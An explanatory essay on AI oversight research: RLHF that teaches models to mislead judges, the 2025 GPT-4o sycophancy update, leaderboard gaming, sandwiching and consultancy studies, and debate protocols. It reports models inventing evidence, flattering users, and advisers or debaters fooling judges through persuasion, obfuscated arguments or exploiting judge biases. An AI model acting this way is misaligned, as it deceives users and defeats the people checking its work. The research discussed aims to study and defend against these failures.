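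The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the increase. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance.

After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of its "statement and statistics", which the model had made up. The model's wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed all three to five of a judge's tests. Before RLHF, wrong programs had typically failed the first test.

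Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's code. The preference models scored answers without seeing the passages being asked about. The language model saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. It could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

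They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena preference model, this time with full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the test with human judges.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the first author of the original paper replied that limited information is part of a realistic set-up. This reply has some merit, because a judge often can't check a highly capable system's answer either, and a preference model trained on that judge's verdicts might do no better. But a capable system would usually have read the passage. The original figures therefore describe an unfavourable case, in which neither the model nor its scorer knew enough, and aren't a good estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna and colleagues accept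 that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in products that learn from users' feedback.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

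In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

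Before the release, OpenAI tested the update against the existing version with a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. The automated test results also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy.

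OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over concerns about it, even when user tests look good.

This episode involved a real product judged by ordinary users, not a small laboratory model, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the same training without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't say how much of the change that reward caused. The episode does show that a model can pass a user test because of the behaviour that makes it worse. A general feeling from a few testers was weaker evidence by the usual standards, but it was a more useful warning than the user test.

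### Public voting and the Llama 4 entry

Developers also compete for approval in public. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. It provides no answer key, so a voter who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads.

Votes on the site favour agreement, sometimes even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the more agreeable response beat the less agreeable one by 23.4 percentage points. Across all the votes they studied, the margin was 8.6 points.

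*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how developers can select for such votes. The site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This resembles the toy model, except that developers select among whole models instead of single answers.

This selects partly for luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a company that could choose to publish only the higher score would have gained several places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper's simulations also show a benefit from testing more versions, but the paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points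 for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Companies can train on the prompts and votes they collect from Chatbot Arena. In one study, researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little, so the model had adapted to the site more than it had improved in general. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result, but they published their method.

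Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. The published score therefore told people choosing a model little about the one they could use.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards of this kind measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That is an overstatement, since raters reward truthful answers as well as agreeable ones. But a higher score can't show whether a model's answers are more truthful or more agreeable.

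### How sycophantic are models in 2026?

If training on approval were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should rise sharply when preference training begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small open models whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. It measured how often a model gives up a correct answer in maths or medicine when the user objects, and how often it sides with the user's stated opinions. It also measured social sycophancy, such as validating people who ask for advice or accepting their assumptions without question.

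This table gives the lowest and highest scores among the three models at each stage:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Social sycophancy | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

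Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Each model had more than half of its final social sycophancy score before fine-tuning, and almost all of the increase after that came during training on example answers. One of the largest later increases came from a stage that rewards answers a computer can check, during which OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose from 82% to 94%.

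These results are evidence against the view that raters' preferences are the main cause. They don't rule out approval as an earlier influence, because the people and models that write example answers may also tend to write what users like. A high score also doesn't always mean flattery, since a model that sides with a user on politics might have given the same answer to anyone.

Different tests also give different results, so no single percentage can show how sycophantic a model is. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models and found that dropping an answer when a user objects was largely absent before fine-tuning, whereas Yang's group found high rates at that stage. The difference may be partly because models that haven't yet learned to hold a conversation are hard to test this way. *Are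 You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the first of Yang's tests, cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

Developers have tried several ways to train sycophancy out of models. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind fine-tuned models on artificial conversations in which the model disagrees with users' mistakes, and sycophancy fell, including on prompts outside the training set. Anthropic has stated that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than its predecessor. This is the developer's own figure, and a relative reduction doesn't show how often the model still gives in.

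Changing what a preference model rewards may only partly reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations their preference model scored, the model favoured sycophantic answers less but still performed much worse than a scorer that always knew the truth.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose scoring instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with instructions emphasising these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, so this small difference suggests that rewriting the instructions wouldn't remove most of the sycophancy.

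Giving a model information about its user can undo some of the progress. In the same paper, the researchers tested 14 models with and without a short user profile placed just before the question. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points, more than twice the effect of the scoring instructions. A developer who tests for sycophancy without such profiles may underestimate how often it happens in a chatbot that stores information about its users.

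Yao and colleagues measured how firmly each model held its answer before a user objected. When the objection named a different answer, most of the fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A judge who tests an answer by suggesting another therefore learns little when the model switches, and may become more confident in their own mistake.

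## How can researchers tell whether a judge is checking or deferring?

When a judge accepts a right answer, the verdict doesn't show whether the judge checked it or assumed that the system is usually right. The difference appears when the system is wrong, because only a judge who checks can notice the mistake.

Researchers can look for the difference between checking and deferring with the kind of test described in the first section, in which they know the answers and the judges don't. They have the judges work with an AI system under different sets of rules and compare how often the judges reach the correct answer under each set. But the results depend heavily on what the judges already know and how often the system is right.

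### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a version of this test called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get good medical advice from GPT-3 without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. Their position is like that of anyone using a system that knows more than the best doctors, except that experts can still grade the results.

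*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test of the idea, in simplified form. The test used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so it didn't need experts to mark the responses. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to search. Participants could chat with an Anthropic model however they liked.

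| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Estimate for experts, or for readers with no time limit | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the model or people alone, which was encouraging, but each column of results comes from only four people. The researchers had removed a fifth person from each group because that person, working alone, did better than the model, which breaks the assumption behind sandwiching. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which is impossible for an unsolved problem.

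The model also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the four participants' combined vote had the maximum confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right 81% of the time.

### A gain that needs no checking

Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues thought this had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they ended up getting right and 5.6 on those they ended up getting wrong, and did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

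They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The exam questions had four options, so people who score 57% alone could know about 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they instead deferred to the model on the other 57% of questions, and it was right on 57% of those (its score with a plain prompt), a rough estimate of their score would be 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 76%. That is almost exactly what people with the model scored, and this strategy involves no checking.

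The calculation is generous because it assumes that the model does as well on questions people don't know as on the ones they do, when people and the model probably find the same questions hard. The transcripts are also inconclusive, since people may send more messages because a question is difficult. And the rule can't explain the gain on the story questions, where participants had no prior knowledge and the number of messages made no difference.

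Still, the possibility matters because this kind of gain shrinks as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, judges following the same rule would add only about two points to the model's own score.

### Why the adviser's accuracy changes the result

In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides. Researchers usually assign the adviser's side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who always defers scores 50%. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 study by Khan and others found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

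In open consultancy, the adviser picks the side it argues for. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, also wanted researchers to train the adviser to convince judges. Later studies, including Recchia's, have left out that training, so their advisers are easier to resist. A capable adviser usually picks the right side, so a judge who always defers is usually right.

The effect of this choice is easy to calculate with the letters from the first section, where *p* is the share of answers that are right, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the right answers and *f* of the wrong ones. On two-choice questions,

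judge's accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

A judge who always defers has an accuracy of *p*. To beat that, a judge has to catch more wrong answers than the right answers they reject:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) > *p*(1 − *a*)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones:

| Adviser is right | This judge scores | Always deferring scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 70% | 50% |
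| 75% of the time | 80% | 75% |
| 95% of the time | 88% | 95% |

The judge is equally good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in every row. It looks far better than a judge who always defers when the adviser argues a randomly assigned side, but it would be more accurate if it always deferred to an adviser that is right 95% of the time.

The judge can still be useful. In the last row, it lets through 2.5 wrong answers per hundred instead of 5, but it also rejects 9.5 right ones. That could be a good tradeoff if the system is proposing drug doses and a poor one if it is suggesting film titles.

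Random assignment produces as many wrong answers as right ones, so researchers learn more about how judges handle mistakes. But it doesn't reproduce the situation that worries Recchia's group, in which judges trust a system because they know it is usually right. A model may also argue weakly for an answer it wouldn't have chosen. Open consultancy includes both the mistakes a model makes by itself and the reputation that leads people to overlook them.

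### When people do worse than the model they are checking

In a preliminary study using open consultancy, Recchia's group had 192 participants each answer four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model got three of each person's four right when they asked it directly. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, questioned the model without access to the web, and then stated their probabilities again.

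Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, which is less than the 75% the model scored alone and they would have scored by copying its answers.

The extended version of the paper gives enough detail to work out where participants lost points. Each saw one question that the model had got wrong, 192 in all, and they answered 72 of these (37.5%) correctly. Their overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions that the model had got right. Compared with always deferring to the model, they gained about 9 points by catching its mistakes and lost about 13 by rejecting its right answers.

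Even the 72 successes weren't all due to checking. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 argued for the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants did check, either by getting the model to contradict itself or by piecing the answer together from its responses. But looking for contradictions wouldn't expose a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

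Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the planned tests showed no clear overall benefit. In an unplanned analysis, they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

### Twenty minutes of research

People might have failed because they had no independent source to check against. In the main study, participants could research GPT-4's answers online, but they became more confident in its wrong answers after doing so. The 106 participants were freelancers who had completed a trial version of the task. They worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks for $17.50 per question. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly.

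One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained that one sentence used the word for crying and the other the word for screaming. Participants could look up both words, and one group received AI-written research questions suggesting this.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then web research | 73% |
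| Web research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% |

After hours of research, participants who saw GPT-4's answers averaged about 75%, which is exactly what they would have scored by accepting every answer. The ten people without AI help had the same average, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. This group was too small to show that the AI held good researchers back, and its members weren't assigned at random. But if most participants who saw GPT-4's answers accepted most of them, we would expect their scores to be similar, as they were.

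The confidence ratings are stronger evidence. Judges who weigh what they find correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers, but Recchia's participants became more confident in them. A judge can still be right to gain confidence in some wrong answers. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 AI answers a 75% chance of being right, and 75 of them are. Research contradicts 10 of the 25 wrong answers and none of the right ones. The judge should then give those 10 no chance of being right and raise the other 90 to 83%, since 75 of the 90 are right. The 90 include 15 wrong answers that the judge can't identify, but the judge's average confidence across all 25 wrong answers falls from 75% to 50%.

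Their explanations help to show why. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation, even when they had hardly understood the material. One found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another couldn't follow the legal sources and relied on the belief that "more often than not, AI is correct". Deferring for that reason is sensible when the AI is right three times out of four, but the judge still hasn't checked the answer.

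Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to detect its mistakes. Confirmation bias is one possible reason for their rising confidence. Another is that the easiest sources to find may be misleading, which could partly explain why GPT-4 failed on these questions and could mislead an unbiased reader too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a larger group to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

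The research questions were a weak form of help. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged only 39% likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of the study, people who received the questions did slightly worse than the others. In the second wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer, the difference disappeared, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

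Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods on questions with two possible answers, and they say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. The main study had enough participants to detect a gain of about four questions out of 48, but it could have missed a smaller one. They also expect that confirmation bias might be weaker with better methods or expert judges.

### Does hiding a text imitate a gap in ability?

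The judges in these studies were weaker than the system for different reasons. Bowman's participants didn't have time to read the stories, whereas Recchia's had time and a search engine but lacked the training. Some experiments go further and show the judge none of the story except short excerpts that the advisers choose to quote.

Hiding a text from the judge takes little effort and gives researchers a reliable answer key, because anyone who reads the whole story can answer the questions. But the judge lacks only information, so if an adviser quotes the sentence in which a character confesses, the judge understands it as well as the adviser does. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) pointed out that the gap between them shrinks as the conversation goes on. Every turn adds quotations, until the judge has more or less read the story and can ignore the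 arguments. Judges also have to stay off the internet, where the stories are available.

Quoting relevant material to a judge doesn't close a gap in ability. Bowman's example is a question about how many distinct isomers (molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements) a chemical reaction produces. One clue is that an intermediate product is bright yellow. Even if an adviser quotes all the relevant chemistry, a judge without the training won't know what the colour implies.

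That question comes from GPQA, a set of questions written by people with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics. Other specialists in the same subfield can answer them, but people with equally advanced training in a different field do poorly even after searching online for half an hour or more. Their position is much closer to that of a judge facing a more capable system.

Experiments that show a text to the adviser but hide it from the judge are good evidence about whether judges can get an adviser to reveal what it knows. They are weaker evidence about whether judges can evaluate reasoning they couldn't have produced or followed alone. A method that fails when the judge lacks only the text will probably fail when the judge also lacks the relevant training, but success in the first case doesn't guarantee success in the second.

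### Stronger models and expert judges

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models by now, and it is harder to test judges against better models because they make fewer mistakes. A system that is right 98% of the time will make about one mistake on a set of 48 questions, which is far too few to show whether judges catch mistakes. Researchers can add more wrong answers, but then the system no longer deserves the trust they want to study. They can also use harder questions, but then the correct answers are harder to establish. Sandwiching has a related limit because it needs experts who are better than the model.

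Even the very experienced radiologists in the first section did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a similar result from 2020, in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also cites a 2018 study of courts in Kentucky, where judges adjusted to the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool and then drifted back to their earlier habits. Deference can therefore change over time, so a single session may not predict how much people will defer after months of use. But these are studies of decision aids, not of experts questioning a system that can argue back.

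Researchers could also give the judge a stronger ally. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model reads a person's conversation with a model that may be working against them and, after each turn, either sends the person private advice or stays silent. This may protect people from manipulation, but it also gives them a second system to defer to. Someone who drops a wrong answer because the second model advised against it may not have checked anything. To find out whether people are checking, researchers would need to include cases where the second model is wrong and compare people's results with those of someone who always follows its advice.

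### What a test should report

Researchers should report a judge's accuracy separately for questions the system got right and questions it got wrong, because a judge who defers can have the same overall accuracy as one who checks. If a system is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer scores 75%. A judge who accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones also scores 75%, but only this second judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. These rates also matter for theory, since the mathematical guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Whoever uses the method has to supply both figures.

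Researchers should also report what a judge would have scored by always deferring. Without that figure, the rise from 55% to 71% in Recchia's preliminary study would look like a success.

Calibration matters because people act on confident verdicts, but good calibration doesn't show that a judge checked the answers. If a system is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer and always claims to be 75% sure is perfectly calibrated. In the preliminary study, participants who hadn't read arguments for both sides deferred more, yet they did better on the Brier score, which measures how far people's stated probabilities are from the truth. Researchers should also report judges' confidence separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong.

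Finally, researchers should break down the results by how hard the questions are for unaided judges. On easy questions, judges can beat the system by using what they already know. If they also beat it on questions where they would otherwise be guessing, prior knowledge can't explain why.

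## Does debate between AI systems help a weaker judge?

A judge who consults a single AI adviser has to find the adviser's mistakes alone. Debate adds a second AI system, which argues for the opposing answer and wins by exposing those mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

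1. Two AI systems, often copies of the same model, get the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The last rule makes the game zero-sum, so one debater can gain only what the other loses. A debater that lets a false claim pass therefore gives up a chance to win.

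The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent with the facts, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues don't assume it always holds, and say people will have to test it in each setting. Debate also partly addresses a worry raised by the persuasion trials, in which AI was more persuasive than elite human debaters. The judge in a debate hears equally skilled persuaders on both sides, so skill alone shouldn't decide the result.

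Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might favor Bali at first because it sounds warmer, switch to Alaska after Alice's reply, and switch back after Bob's. So the debate should stop only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure before then.

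### A debate that ends with one easy check

Some debates can narrow a large question down to a tiny one. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, which works with small numbers too. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The rules make Alice split the count into two halves, and Bob picks the half that is wrong. They repeat this until only one number is left:

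| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 isn't | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge only had to add up Alice's figures and test one number, instead of counting all the primes. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 rounds. If Alice had given the right answer, her figures for each half would have been right too, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

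*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about software. Alice submits a large program, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that relies on a library (code written by someone else). Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

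### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. To see how much debate could add, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that it stays practical as questions get longer. Without help, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If one AI system proposes solutions and the judge checks them, they can answer questions in the class NP. Sudoku is an example, since a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in.

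With debate, the judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. In symbols, Alice wins a debate with one statement from each side if

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

That is, there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge *H* still says yes to the question *q*. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every", which takes debate beyond NP.

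Go also illustrates how one short debate can represent a huge number of possible arguments. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move was good, but can count the score after two champions have finished the game. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never misapplies the rules. Irving and colleagues therefore call the proof an analogy, and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

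### Can a debater exploit the judge's biases?

Human judges make mistakes, sometimes even about simple claims. Recchia and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, describe human biases as an important reason to be unsure whether truthful arguments will have the advantage that debate needs. If judges tend to believe whoever writes more, for instance, a dishonest debater with a weak case could win by writing more.

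*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls this "judge hacking". One possible remedy is for the honest debater to point out the trick. Another, which the paper takes from theoretical work by Voudouris and others, is to use a panel of judges with different biases. Neither helps much if all the judges share a bias and don't recognise it, so experiments are needed to find out how well debate works with biased people.

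### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail with an unbiased judge. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a mistake, but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain this with another question about primes. Suppose *x* is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that *x* isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and a common form of encryption relies on how hard they are to find.

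Alice nevertheless claims that *x* is prime. She splits the numbers below *x* into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that this is false but cannot tell which range to dispute. If he guesses, the range he picks will probably contain no factor, and Alice will win.

The judge can't trust Bob's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this problem also arose naturally outside mathematics, in experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020 in which people debated physics questions.

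Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. This removes the problem but gives up most of debate's efficiency. In the software example, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the program works, even though the debate was meant to examine only one part.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol doesn't require Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At the end, a person judges one small claim directly. In that last round,

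Alice's gain = *s* × (*v* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability, *v* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and *s* is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if Alice said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's estimates at one level with those at the next, so Bob also loses by being inconsistent.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

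But suppose all ten subclaims are true, Alice knows it, and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can still give each a 90% chance of being true, insist that one of them is false, and reject the conclusion. Alice can show that any single subclaim is true, but she gains only 0.1 by doing so. The protocol therefore works best for arguments whose conclusions still hold when each part is slightly uncertain.

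Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ = 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 5% limit on each step's chance of error gives no assurance about the conclusion.

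The main theorem has two parts. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument, she comes out ahead on average whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average gain low without using much more computing power than she does, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a right answer whose only available argument is unstable, but it doesn't reward a wrong answer for having an obfuscated argument.

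These guarantees have several limits:

- The computing power that the proof allows Bob grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can use only a few.
- The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method for constructing one requires knowing the right answers. Training would have to find the strategy some other way.
- The guarantees concern average rewards, so a judge can still get individual debates wrong.
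- The theorem treats the person's final judgement as ground truth, which leaves the problem of biased judges unsolved.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem, because an earlier version defined stability in a way that didn't work. The paper includes advice for experiments with language models, but its results are purely theoretical.

### Do judges gain from the arguments or from the evidence?

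In the earliest debate experiment, the debaters mostly showed the judge evidence. Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. The judge saw only the few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels revealed, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Later researchers had debaters argue about long stories that the judge couldn't read. Carro and colleagues' summary of this work says that debates of one or two turns didn't help judges in 2022. In 2023, Michael and others found that longer debates between people helped judges more than consultancy did, and in 2024 Khan and others found that debates between strong language models also helped. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in Khan's study reached up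 to 88% accuracy. But when Kenton and others gave debaters and judges the same information in 2024, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered without help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage also shrinks when judges can read the story themselves. At least part of the benefit in the story experiments therefore came from access to quoted passages, which wouldn't help a judge who lacks the training to understand them.

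### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. They screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. The judges had to decide whether claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

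Judges first gave a verdict and a confidence rating. They then spent about 11 minutes either following a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or talking to a single GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side. Both formats had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. Each format had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
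|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven points more accurate, whereas consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptical judges, though the 4.7-point advantage could be chance (p = 0.2). The difference in debate's advantage between the two groups could also be chance (p = 0.13), so these results don't show that debate works better for people with mainstream beliefs.

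Consultancy was dangerous mainly because consultants talked judges out of correct answers. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct verdict, the judge abandoned it in 51% of sessions. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. Having a second debater apparently prevented much of this harm.

Debate also improved calibration. Judges' Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

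Random assignment makes consultancy a weak baseline, as the previous section explained, but the rise from 63.2% to 70.1% doesn't depend on the comparison with consultancy. The study can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments, because the researchers gave GPT-4o relevant scientific sources to cite and no group of judges read those sources without a debate.

### A 2026 test without source texts

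Carro and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer model and no source texts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments in three turns of at most 100 words each. In one pair of statements, the true one was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it promoted exploratory research. People who believe that supersonic airliners never existed are likely to choose the false one. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief of this kind.

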